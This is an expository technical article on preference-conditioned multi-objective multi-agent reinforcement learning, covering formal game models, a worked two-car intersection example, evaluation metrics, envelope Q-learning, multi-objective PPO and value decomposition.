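# Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

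## Reward vectors, preference weights and interacting agents

Preference-conditioned multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning that trains several interacting agents to pursue several objectives at once. The agents receive an extra input, a list of weights that sets how much each objective counts. A city that wanted calmer streets could then change the preference weights given to its traffic-signal controllers instead of retraining them. The field combines the older fields of multi-objective reinforcement learning, which usually studies a single agent, and multi-agent reinforcement learning, which usually studies a single objective. In *MOMAland*, a collection of benchmark environments, Felten, Ucak and colleagues (2024) argue that many and perhaps most complex problems of social relevance involve both multiple agents and multiple objectives. They say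 researchers often simplify such problems by hard-coding a trade-off or by having one central agent make every decision.

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, maps observations to action probabilities. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average return. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$.

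When the reward is a single number, the designer must decide in advance how many seconds of delay are worth one near miss. Multi-objective reinforcement learning postpones that decision. The environment reports $K$ quantities separately, as a reward vector $\mathbf{r} = (r_1, \dots, r_K)$, so the return is also a vector. One way to rank such vectors is to use a preference vector $\mathbf{w} = (w_1, \dots, w_K)$, which holds $K$ non-negative weights that sum to 1. Linear scalarization uses these weights to turn a reward or return vector into one number, the weighted sum $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r} = \sum_k w_k r_k$. For example, a return of 4 on progress and 3 on safety, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, comes to 3.9. Any rule that maps a return vector to one number is called a utility function. The weighted sum is the simplest, but there are also non-linear ones, such as a function that equals zero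 until safety reaches a threshold.

A preference-conditioned policy takes $\mathbf{w}$ as an input alongside the observation. *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes it as $\pi(a \mid s, \mathbf{w})$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ under preference $\mathbf{w}$. The paper trains a simulated humanoid robot whose gait changes with the weights. $N$ agents can have up to $N$ different preference vectors, and the list of them all is called the preference profile.

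### Two cars at a crossing

*Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts with two autonomous vehicles at an intersection without signals. If both put efficiency first, they may collide, and if both put safety first, they may both sit and wait. The payoffs below, which are this reference's own, turn that situation into a one-move game in which each car chooses Go or Wait and receives a reward vector (progress, safety). The first vector in each cell belongs to car 1.

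| | Car 2: Go | Car 2: Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1: Go** | (2, 0) and (2, 0) | (4, 3) and (1, 4) |
| **Car 1: Wait** | (1, 4) and (4, 3) | (0, 4) and (0, 4) |

A car with weight 0.9 on progress and 0.1 on safety always goes. If the other car goes, Go is worth 1.8 to it and Wait 1.3. If the other car waits, Go is worth 3.9 and Wait 0.4. A car with the weights reversed always waits, because Go is worth 0.2 and Wait 3.7 when the other car goes, and Go is worth 3.1 and Wait 3.6 when the other car waits. Two cars that favor progress therefore both go, two that favor safety both wait, and in a mixed pair the car that favors progress goes while the other waits.

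| Progress weights of the two cars | What they do | Total (progress, safety) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | both go | (4, 0) |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | both wait | (0, 8) |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | the first goes, the second waits | (5, 7) |

The car with progress weight 0.9 does the same thing in the first pairing and the last, yet it collects (2, 0) in one and (4, 3) in the other. The outcome depends on the whole preference profile, and no agent's own weights settle it. More weight on progress does not even buy more progress: two cars at 0.9 make 4 units between them, the mixed pair 5. (These weights are extreme enough that each car has one best action whatever the other does. At 0.5 the best action depends on the other car, and the analysis needs the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone.)

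One return vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. Among the totals, (5, 7) dominates (4, 0). Neither (5, 7) nor (0, 8) dominates the other, because the first has more progress and the second more safety. The undominated vectors, here (5, 7) and (0, 8), form the Pareto front. When all weights are positive, a dominated vector can never have the highest weighted sum. The two cars at 0.9 still end up at (4, 0) because each car maximizes the weighted sum of its own vector, not of the total.

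### One shared reward vector, or one for each agent

The formal models of the field differ on exactly this point. The more general is the multi-objective partially observable stochastic game. In the definition of Felten and colleagues, with $N \geq 2$ agents and $K \geq 2$ objectives, it consists of

- a set of states $S$;
- a set of joint actions $A = A_1 \times \dots \times A_N$, one action from each agent;
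- a transition function, which gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and the joint action;
- a reward function $\mathbf{R}_i$ for each agent $i$, which returns a vector of $K$ numbers for a state, a joint action and the state that follows;
- a set of joint observations, and an observation function that gives the probability of each.

Each agent sees only its own observation, not the state, so it needs some memory of what it has observed and done. Agent $i$'s expected return is a vector,
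$$\mathbf{v}_i^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{R}_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t, s_{t+1}) \,\middle|\, \pi\right],$$
where $\pi$ is the joint policy of all the agents, of which agent $i$ controls only its own part.

The second model is the multi-objective decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or multi-objective Dec-POMDP. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) defines it with the same components as the first model, except that all agents share a single vector-valued reward function $\mathbf{R}$. For a given $\mathbf{w}$, the task is to find the joint policy with the highest $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$, where $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$ is the team's expected return vector. One MOMAland environment can be set up as either model. In it, tourists choose sections of a beach, and the objectives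 concern how crowded a section is and how mixed its visitors are. The problem is a stochastic game if each tourist receives the reward of their own section, and a Dec-POMDP if everyone receives the sum over all sections.

The crossing example also changes if both cars receive the total of their reward vectors instead of their own. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for both cars, Go/Go is worth 3.6 to each, Wait/Wait is worth 0.8, and one car going while the other waits is worth 5.2. The best outcome is now for one car to go, whereas under the same weights both cars went when each received its own vector. The cars still have to coordinate, because the rewards do not determine which one should go.

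The simple notion of a Pareto front also no longer applies when each agent has its own reward vector. In their survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues point out that a joint policy can be the only Pareto-optimal one for one agent and dominated for another. At the crossing, changing from Go/Go to Go/Wait improves both entries in the reward vector of the car that goes, but the car that waits gains safety and loses progress. Felten and colleagues therefore stack the agents' return vectors as the rows of a matrix, and rank one joint policy above another only if no agent does worse on any objective and at least one agent does better on at least one. They report few if any established ways to evaluate an algorithm by this standard. Most metrics in use require a shared reward vector.

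### Training together, acting alone

While one agent learns, the others are learning too, so an action that worked well early in training may stop working later. Researchers usually address this non-stationarity with centralized training and decentralized execution, in which agents learn with access to everyone's information but act only on their own observations. Each agent typically has an actor, the network that chooses its actions, and a critic, a network that estimates the expected return. Xia and Herrmann's critic, for example, receives the observations and actions of all agents during training and is not used afterward. A vector critic estimates a return for each of the $K$ objectives, keeping them separate until the weights combine them.

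A shared reward also makes credit assignment difficult, because it does not show which agent was responsible for it. An agent that contributes little can still collect high rewards because its teammates do well, which is known as the "lazy agent" problem. One remedy is a counterfactual comparison, in which the critic compares the value of the team's joint action with its value when only one agent's action is changed. The difference is that agent's credit.

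Xia and Herrmann compute this credit separately for each objective. In a simplified version using the totals at the crossing, car 1 goes and car 2 waits, for a total of (5, 7). If car 1 had waited instead, the total would have been (0, 8), so its credit is (5, −1). If car 2 had gone instead, the total would have been (4, 0), so its credit is (1, 7). Car 1 supplied the progress and car 2 the safety, which a single number per car would not show.

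### Scoring a set of trade-offs

A preference-conditioned policy produces a return vector for each $\mathbf{w}$, so evaluating it means scoring a set of vectors. Three measures are commonly used for this.

Hypervolume is the size of the region of objective space that the set dominates, measured from a reference point. Felten and colleagues recommend a pessimistic reference point, typically an estimate of the worst possible value on each objective. Hypervolume grows when solutions improve or cover more of the front. In the crossing example, the two undominated totals, (5, 7) and (0, 8), have a hypervolume of 35 from the reference point (0, 0). All of it comes from (5, 7), because the box under (0, 8) has no width. From (−1, −1), the hypervolume is 49, of which (0, 8) contributes 1. Hypervolumes with different reference points are therefore not comparable, and the choice of point determines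 how much the extreme solutions matter.

The expected utility metric averages the scalarized return over preference vectors drawn from a distribution. Felten and colleagues write it as
$$\mathrm{EU} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\left[\max_{\mathbf{v}}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}\right],$$
where $\mathbf{v}$ runs over the solutions found. For the crossing, with the progress weight distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, (5, 7) alone scores 6, and adding (0, 8) raises the score to about 6.08. The metric assumes linear utility. In this form, it takes the best solution in the set for each $\mathbf{w}$, whichever input produced that solution, so a good score does not show that the policy responded to its weights.

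Sparsity measures the gaps between solutions on the front. The common formula sorts the solutions along each objective, squares the gap between each pair of neighbors, adds up the squares and divides by the number of solutions minus one. The two crossing solutions are 5 apart on progress and 1 apart on safety, so their sparsity is (5² + 1²) / (2 − 1) = 26. Lower is better because a user who wants an intermediate trade-off is more likely to find one. But a few solutions bunched in one corner would score far lower than these two, so sparsity means little without hypervolume. Metrics with similar names can also use different formulas. *MOCHA* (2026), a paper on multi-objective co-design, reports "spacing", the standard deviation of each solution's distance to its nearest neighbor, which is zero for any two solutions, however far apart they are.

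### Whose reward and whose utility

The formal models specify which reward vector each agent receives, but not who values it or how. Rădulescu and colleagues classify settings by both reward and utility. Rewards are either team rewards or individual rewards. Utility is team utility when all agents serve one interest, individual utility when each serves its own, and social choice when the goal is some measure of welfare across all agents. The survey keeps five of the six possible combinations and gives examples for most of them.

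| | Team utility | Social choice | Individual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team reward** | One outcome, one interest: a football team, a single company | One outcome, and a welfare function over everyone's valuation of it: traffic, with pollution and fair waiting times | One outcome that each agent values differently: players on a joint quest in an online game |
| **Individual reward** | Excluded | Separate outcomes under a welfare function: an auction | Separate outcomes and separate valuations: two commuters who each choose a taxi or a train |

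The survey calls the excluded combination "not realistic". Even if all agents apply the same utility function, they apply it to different return vectors and get different numbers, so their interests can still conflict. For example, the two cars at 0.9 have identical weights but individual rewards, and they end up with a result that neither would have picked.

Later papers do not always follow this classification. *Achieving Equilibrium Under Utility Heterogeneity* (Li, Luo and colleagues, AAAI 2026) also counts five settings, but it places the algorithm MO-MIX under team utility with individual reward, a combination that the original leaves empty. Xia and Herrmann describe MO-MIX as a method that learns cooperative policies for different trade-offs, which would fit more naturally under team reward and team utility. That setting is by far the most common in the literature, according to Rădulescu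 and colleagues. In principle it is also the easiest, since one central controller could choose the joint action for all agents, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The classification assumes that a utility function represents what some user wants, but the weights in trained systems often serve another purpose. Wang and colleagues give each agent its own reward vector and weights, which resembles the setting of individual rewards with individual utilities. However, they judge the result by a shared team objective, and the weights are used to coordinate the agents rather than to represent anyone's interests. The meaning of a preference vector therefore depends on its purpose in a given system, and the literature contains four views of that purpose.

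Preference weights can be a single setting for the whole team, with someone outside the team choosing one preference vector for every agent. They can also be roles that team members learn, so that one car leans toward going and the other toward yielding because the team does better that way. In a third use, the weights represent each agent's own interests, which the other agents may not know. Li and colleagues try to solve this case. In a fourth, the weights are drawn at random to make a population of agents varied. In the driving simulations of *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), every agent samples new reward coefficients at the start of each training episode, and a single network learns to drive in all the resulting styles.

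## How one network learns a policy for every preference

All four uses of preference weights require a policy whose behavior changes with $\mathbf{w}$. Researchers first trained such policies for single agents, and multi-agent algorithms reuse most of the techniques.

The obvious method is to train once per weight vector. The designer fixes $\mathbf{w}$, scalarizes the reward, runs ordinary reinforcement learning, saves the policy and starts again with the next $\mathbf{w}$. The number of runs grows quickly with the number of objectives. Weights in steps of 0.1 make 11 vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Every run also relearns skills that all the policies share, such as how to steer. Early work reduced this repetition by reusing policies. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2005 method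 in which the agent keeps its finished policies and starts each new run from the one with the highest weighted return under the new weights.

A single network can instead take $\mathbf{w}$ as an input, so that one training run covers many weight vectors. *PCHC* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such a network with separate policies trained at fixed weights on two tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, walking and getting up after a fall. The single conditioned policy did about as well as the separate policies at the same weights. Each task had only two objectives, so the comparison is weak evidence about problems with five or nine.

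### The training cycle

The early deep-learning versions extend Q-learning. In its ordinary form, a network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterward. After each step the algorithm computes a target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, and moves the estimate toward it. With several objectives, the network takes $\mathbf{w}$ as an extra input and outputs a vector $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$ with one entry per objective. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, train it in this cycle:

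1. Draw a preference vector $\mathbf{w}$ at the start of an episode.
2. At each step, usually take the action with the highest $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$, and sometimes a random one.
3. Store the state, action, reward vector and next state in a memory called the replay buffer, without the weights.
4. Draw a batch of stored transitions and, separately, a fresh batch of preference vectors.
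5. Compute a target for every pair of transition and preference vector, and adjust the network toward these targets.

Relabeling, which means drawing new weights for old data, lets the method learn more from each transition. The environment's response to an action does not depend on the agent's preferences, so a transition collected under one $\mathbf{w}$ is equally valid for training under any other. Pairing it with 32 preference vectors yields 32 training examples. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023), a survey of the field, compares this to hindsight experience replay, in which an agent that missed its goal learns from the attempt as if the place it reached had been the goal. The argument is weaker with several agents because, if the others also act on the weights, different weights would have changed their actions and therefore the next state.

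Relabeling cannot supply experience that the agent never had. Abels and colleagues studied this problem with weights that change during learning. In their Minecart environment, a cart digs up two kinds of ore and burns fuel, and the weights act as current prices. The space of weights divides into seven regions, each with a different best policy. For each transition, their conditioned network trains on the current weights $\mathbf{w}_t$ and on a randomly chosen earlier weight vector $\mathbf{w}_j$:
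$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\,\big|\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}_t} - \mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w}_t)\big| + \big|\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}_j} - \mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w}_j)\big|\,\Big],$$
where $\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w})$ and $a^*$ is the next action with the highest $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s',a,\mathbf{w})$. The first term adapts the network to the current weights, and the second keeps it from forgetting what it learned for earlier ones. The table gives the average regret per episode, which is how far the weighted return falls short of the best possible policy's.

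| Method | Abrupt weight changes | Gradual weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| Network without $\mathbf{w}$ as input | 0.324 | 0.398 |
| Separate network for each weight vector | 0.255 | 0.718 |
| Conditioned network, current and earlier weights | 0.253 | 0.222 |
| Conditioned network, current weights only | 0.347 | 0.221 |
| Conditioned network, earlier weights only | 0.288 | 0.278 |
| Conditioned network with one number per action, earlier weights only | 0.338 | 0.435 |

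Separate networks keep up when prices jump every 50,000 steps, but when prices drift constantly, none of them has time to converge. Training on the current weights alone fails after long stable periods because the network overfits to one set of prices. The methods in the last two rows select weights in the same way, but the network that predicts a single weighted number does much worse than the one that predicts a vector.

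Even with the best loss, the network learns less well when its replay buffer holds only recent behavior. Abels and colleagues added a second buffer that keeps whole episodes whose return vectors lie far apart. This cut the conditioned network's regret from 0.253 to 0.180 when the preference weights changed abruptly. It made almost no difference when they changed gradually, because the ordinary buffer still held relevant experience.

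### Borrowing from other preferences

The target of Abels and colleagues does not use the network's estimates for other weight vectors. Suppose the agent finds an excellent route while weighting safety. Even if that route is also good for progress, the update for a progress-heavy $\mathbf{w}$ does not use it. Yang and colleagues remove this restriction with the envelope update, which maximizes over weight vectors as well as actions:
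$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a,\ \mathbf{w}'}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s', a, \mathbf{w}').$$
The update still scores every candidate with the weights $\mathbf{w}$ being trained, but the candidates now include the network's return estimates for other weights $\mathbf{w}'$. In practice $\mathbf{w}'$ ranges over the sampled batch, because searching all possible weights would take too much computation.

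In an example with invented numbers, a single car waits at a crossing, receives the reward vector (0, 1) for progress and safety, and reaches a new state where it can again go or wait. The discount factor is 0.9, and the batch contains two preference vectors.

| Weights given to the network | Next action | Estimated return | Worth under (0.8, 0.2) | Worth under (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | Go | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
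| (0.8, 0.2) | Wait | (1, 3) | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | Go | (4, 3) | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | Wait | (1, 4) | 1.6 | 3.4 |

To train the weights (0.8, 0.2), the ordinary update uses only the estimates made with those weights. It selects Wait, so the target is (0, 1) + 0.9 × (1, 3) = (0.9, 3.7). The envelope update selects the return (4, 3) from the estimates for the cautious weights, so its target is (0, 1) + 0.9 × (4, 3) = (3.6, 3.7). If the current estimate for the first wait is (1, 3) and the network moves it a tenth of the way toward the target, the ordinary update gives (0.99, 3.07) and the envelope update gives (1.26, 3.07). The same transition also trains the weights (0.2, 0.8), for which the best candidate is Wait at (1, 4) and the target is (0.9, 4.6).

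The borrowing is valid because an agent that favors progress can go and then drive as a cautious agent would, so the best policy for the progress-heavy weights must score at least as high as that behavior under those weights. Learning speeds up because a discovery made under one preference is available to all the others at the next update, without new exploration for each. Yang and colleagues prove that, with exact calculations, repeated envelope updates converge to the best achievable weighted return for every $\mathbf{w}$. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, and taking a maximum over more candidates also makes picking an overestimate more likely.

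The authors found the squared distance between the estimate and target vectors hard to minimize directly, because the best vector jumps from one solution to another as the weights change. They start with that loss and gradually shift to the absolute difference between the two vectors' weighted sums. In the example, the squared distance for the weights (0.8, 0.2) is 2.6² + 0.7² = 7.25, and the difference in weighted sums is 3.62 − 1.4 = 2.22.

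The experiments suggest that borrowing matters most when there are many distinct solutions. In one task, an agent walks down a binary tree to one of 64 leaves, each with a different mix of six nutrients and each the best choice for some weights. On a coverage score with a maximum of 1, the envelope method reached 0.987 and the ordinary conditioned update 0.914. In a treasure-hunting task with only 10 treasures, the gap was smaller, with scores of 0.994 for the envelope method and 0.989 for the ordinary update. In a version of Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, the envelope method's average utility was about twice the ordinary update's, at 321 versus 163, though the standard deviations over five runs were 147 and 78. Later researchers adapted the envelope update to teams of agents that share one preference vector.

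The same idea also applies to choosing actions. Generalized policy improvement takes a set of policies with known values and picks, in each state, the action with the highest $\max_{\mathbf{w}'} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w}')$. If the values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good under $\mathbf{w}$ as every policy in the set. In the table above, the car with weights (0.8, 0.2) would wait if it used only its own estimates, and go if it used all four.

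### The policy-gradient version

Policy-gradient methods are better suited to continuous actions, such as joint movements, because they adjust the actor's action probabilities directly. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Terekhov and Gulcehre, 2024) extends the widely used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm to several objectives with only small changes to the networks, and reports that the extended version is more robust than envelope Q-learning.

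After an action, the algorithm uses a vector critic $\mathbf{V}(s,\mathbf{w})$ to compute an advantage $A^{(k)}$ for each objective $k$, which measures how much better the outcome was on that objective than the critic predicted. The algorithm then uses the weights $\mathbf{w}$ to combine these into a single advantage:
$$A^{\mathbf{w}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k A^{(k)}.$$
For example, if an action has an advantage of 2 on progress and −1 on safety, the weights (0.8, 0.2) give a sum of 1.4 and the update makes the action more likely, while (0.2, 0.8) give −0.4 and the update makes it less likely.

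PPO also limits how far the policy can move on one batch of data. Let $\rho$ be the probability of the action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. The actor maximizes the average of
$$L(A) = \min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$
with $A = A^{\mathbf{w}}$. The clip function limits $\rho$ to a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, so raising a good action's probability beyond that range does not increase $L$.

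Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the critic needs $\mathbf{w}$, even though it predicts unweighted returns, because those returns depend on how the policy acts under $\mathbf{w}$. A car that favors progress and one that favors safety can have different expected returns on both objectives from the same position because they will drive differently. PPO learns from actions that the current policy chose under a particular $\mathbf{w}$, so it cannot relabel data the way Q-learning does. Each episode therefore trains one preference, and training on varied preferences requires many episodes. In their humanoid experiments, Li and colleagues simulate 4,096 robots in parallel.

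### Feeding the weights to the network

Most designs concatenate the $K$ weights with the observation. Abels and colleagues first extract features from the image and add the weights only at the layers that compute the Q-values. A few weights are a small part of an input that may contain a hundred sensor readings, so the network can be slow to use them. Replication copies the weights into the input several times, which adds no information but makes them a larger share of it. A hypernetwork is a second network that takes $\mathbf{w}$ and outputs the policy network's parameters. This gives the weights even more influence, since different weights produce different policy networks. *Momba* (Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 robot-control method that works this way.

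Li and colleagues argue that concatenating the preference weights with the network's input is often insufficient for humanoids, because the relationship between weights and movement is so non-linear. The actor in PCHC, their humanoid system, instead blends five smaller expert networks, which have fixed positions at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on a line between the two objectives. The weights set the shape of a Beta distribution, a bell or ramp on the interval from 0 to 1, and its height at each position determines how much that expert contributes. As the weights change, the peak moves along the line and the blend changes smoothly.

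On the getting-up task, the robot used 463 joules and stayed up after 62% of strong pushes when all weight was on energy efficiency, compared with 666 joules and 97% when all weight was on resistance to pushes. With a conventional policy that had fixed reward weights, it used 550 joules and stayed up after 69%. PCHC at equal weights did better on both measures, with 518 joules and 76%. The team also ran the policy on a real Unitree G1 robot and saw the same contrast between the two extreme weightings.

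The evidence for the Beta distribution is weaker. Replacing it with an ordinary trainable network that assigns the experts reduced hypervolume from 313.8 to 306.0 for getting up and from 0.20 to 0.14 for walking. Both versions use the experts, so this comparison does not test the claim that concatenation is too weak. A Beta distribution also handles only two objectives.

### Choosing which preferences to train on

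A network learns little about weights it rarely trains on. The default is to draw $\mathbf{w}$ uniformly from all weight vectors that sum to 1, usually once per episode. When there are many objectives, this rarely produces extreme weights. With five objectives, a uniform draw puts more than 0.9 of the weight on one objective about once in 2,000 draws.

The Dirichlet distribution lets the designer adjust how lopsided the preference vectors are with one number, its concentration. At 1 the distribution is uniform, and below 1 it favors lopsided vectors. Huang and colleagues use 0.5 for their humanoid, so about one episode in 50 puts more than 0.9 of the weight on one of the five objectives. A fixed grid of vectors guarantees even coverage but grows as fast as the outer loop did, so grids are more common in testing. Štafa and colleagues, for example, test each policy on 100 equally spaced vectors.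 In training, they draw new weights once per episode, whereas CAPQL, the 2023 algorithm they build on, draws them at every step.

Adaptive schemes choose the weights with the largest estimated improvement. The most widely known, GPI-LS, combines generalized policy improvement with a search over corner weights, the points at which the best solution found so far changes from one to another. In the two-car crossing, the two undominated totals, (5, 7) and (0, 8), tie at a progress weight of 1/6. A new solution could add the most value at such a tie or at an extreme, where all the weight is on one objective. GPI-LS estimates the possible gain at each corner, trains on the corner with the largest estimate, adds the result to its set of solutions and recomputes the corners.

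*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) adapts GPI-LS to PPO for a simulated truck, with safety, energy cost and driver cost as the objectives. PPO does not learn the action values that generalized policy improvement compares, so the method approximates generalized policy improvement using the action probabilities of the learned policies.

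Adaptive weight selection takes a lot of computing time. In the tests of Štafa and colleagues, GPI-LS needed more than 120 hours for 300,000 steps, and Ambadkar and colleagues left it out of their main results because it did not finish any environment within five days. Momba draws weights uniformly, yet it learned more than GPI-LS from the same number of steps when both made a similar number of network updates per step. Its advantage comes from its network and critic, and on these benchmarks a better network helped more than a better choice of weights.

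### Where to combine the objectives

Somewhere between the reward vector and the change in the actor's parameters, the objectives have to become one signal. An algorithm can combine them at four points:

- **Reward:** weight the rewards at once and train a single ordinary critic.
- **Advantage:** keep a vector critic and weight the advantages, as in $A^{\mathbf{w}}$ above.
- **Loss:** apply PPO's clipping to each objective separately and then add up $\sum_k w_k L(A^{(k)})$.
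- **Gradient:** compute a separate parameter change for each objective. When two changes conflict, the method PCGrad removes from each the part that works against the other before adding them.

Ambadkar and colleagues argue for combining the objectives' losses rather than their advantages. They measured opposing gradients between objectives in 36 to 53% of training steps, and found that adding the advantages early canceled 60 to 65% of their total size. If an action has advantages of 2 and −2 and the weights are equal, the combined advantage is zero and the actor learns nothing from the action. With separate clipping, the actor can still learn from it. If earlier updates on the same batch have already made the action 30% more likely, the positive advantage has passed its clipping limit and no longer contributes a gradient, but the negative one still lowers the action's probability.

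However, the two formulas give the same gradient until clipping takes effect. At the start of each batch, $\rho$ equals 1, so the opposing signals cancel with either formula. Cancellation is sometimes correct, because an action that helps one objective exactly as much as it hurts another of equal weight should be neither encouraged nor discouraged.

Their method, D3PO, nevertheless did very well on simulated robots. On a four-legged walker with two objectives, it reached a hypervolume of about 288,000, against 117,000 for the best competitor, in the same number of environment steps. Part of this improvement comes from an extra loss term that pushes the policies for two nearby preference vectors apart in proportion to the distance between the vectors. In ablations, removing either this term or the late weighting reduced the humanoid's set of trade-offs to a single point.

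Huang and colleagues directly tested the choice of combination point. They trained humanoids in two independently built simulation frameworks, ProtoMotions and MimicKit, to follow a commanded speed while $\mathbf{w}$ controlled five aspects of style: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. The task reward had a fixed weight outside $\mathbf{w}$. Every method trained for 1.2 billion steps with three random seeds. To measure the response, they raised one weight from 0.05 to 0.95 and recorded the average slope of the matching objective ("own response") and the average size of the slopes of the other four ("side effect").

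| Framework | Combined at | Hypervolume | Own response | Side effect | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions | Reward | 0.316 | 0.454 | 0.285 | 0.761 |
| | Advantage | 0.109 | 0.232 | 0.108 | 0.409 |
| | Loss | 0.103 | 0.225 | 0.112 | 0.414 |
| | Gradient | 0.104 | 0.233 | 0.114 | 0.393 |
| MimicKit | Reward | 0.238 | 0.510 | 0.402 | 0.870 |
| | Advantage | 0.298 | 0.485 | 0.350 | 0.865 |
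| | Loss | 0.290 | 0.500 | 0.352 | 0.858 |

In ProtoMotions, combining the objectives at the reward gave about three times the hypervolume of combining them at any later point, and nearly twice the task return. In MimicKit, it gave the lowest hypervolume, and the task returns were almost equal. The frameworks differ in robot, motion data and reward processing, and the experiments do not show which difference reversed the ranking. In ProtoMotions, the policies trained with later combination had low task returns, which suggests that they followed commands less well in general, so their small hypervolume may not be due only to a narrow range of styles.

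Later combination produced smaller side effects in both frameworks. Some side effect is unavoidable in this test because the weights sum to 1, so raising one lowers the other four, and a policy that follows its weights should do worse on those objectives. The ratio of own response to side effect is a fairer measure, and it also favors later combination. In ProtoMotions the ratio was 2.16 for advantages and 1.61 for rewards, and in MimicKit it was 1.39 and 1.27. In a small driving experiment in the same paper, however, combining at the advantage had a slightly larger side effect than combining at the reward.

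Weighting advantages and weighting losses give nearly indistinguishable results in both frameworks, as the formulas imply they should if clipping rarely makes them differ. This is hard to reconcile with the large drop that Ambadkar and colleagues saw when they weighted advantages instead of losses. Their algorithm, robots and training length all differed, so the benefit of weighting losses may depend on the rest of the setup.

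Results from Štafa and colleagues support combining the objectives early, before the critic predicts returns. Momba's critic predicts the probability distribution of the weighted return, which is a single quantity, while CAPQL's critic predicts a vector of average returns. Across seven simulated robot tasks, Momba's hypervolume was about 132% higher than CAPQL's. Much of the gain came from the critic, and even a plain network with the new critic matched or beat the improved network with the old one. This shows that a critic can train a strong conditioned policy without keeping the objectives separate, contrary to what the single-output network in Minecart suggested. It does not show that vector critics are worse, because the new critic also predicts a distribution instead of an average. Such a critic no longer supplies the return vectors that the envelope update compares, but Štafa and colleagues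 outline a variant that retains them.

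## First view: one preference vector for the whole team

The taxis in a fleet, the units in a game squad and the motors of a robot usually work for a single operator. In the first view, the operator chooses one trade-off for the whole system and gives every agent the same preference weights $\mathbf{w}$. The weights describe what the team should achieve, and no agent has a preference of its own.

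*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a scenario that fits this view. A planner can express the costs of commuting delays and pollution in money, but the price of pollution credits will change. The planner therefore prepares a set of policies that includes the best one for any price, then chooses from it after checking the current price. A preference-conditioned team stores the whole set in its networks.

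The argument for giving all agents the same weights $\mathbf{w}$ is based on their shared reward vector. With the same weights, they all maximize the same weighted team return, so no agent can gain at the team's expense. If the operator gave them different weights, they would maximize different returns, and the operator would have to find out which combination of weights leads to the outcome it wants. With shared weights, the operator can change the trade-off by sending a single message to all agents.

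### Splitting the team's value among its agents

Even with a common goal, the agents have to find a good joint action. Three agents with five actions each have 125 joint actions, and ten agents have almost 10 million, so comparing them all soon becomes impractical. The agents also cannot see one another's observations. Value decomposition addresses both problems. Each agent $i$ has a network that estimates a value $Q^i$ for each of its actions, and a mixing function combines the values of the chosen actions into $Q^{tot}$, an estimate of the team's return. Training fits $Q^{tot}$ to the team reward. After training, each agent takes the action with its highest $Q^i$, without using the mixing function.

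This works only if the agents' individual best actions together form the joint action with the highest $Q^{tot}$, a condition that *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the individual-global-max (IGM) principle. Value decomposition networks (VDN) satisfy it by summing the agents' values. QMIX, a later method, allows any mixing function that never decreases when an agent's value increases, which includes the sum and many non-linear functions.

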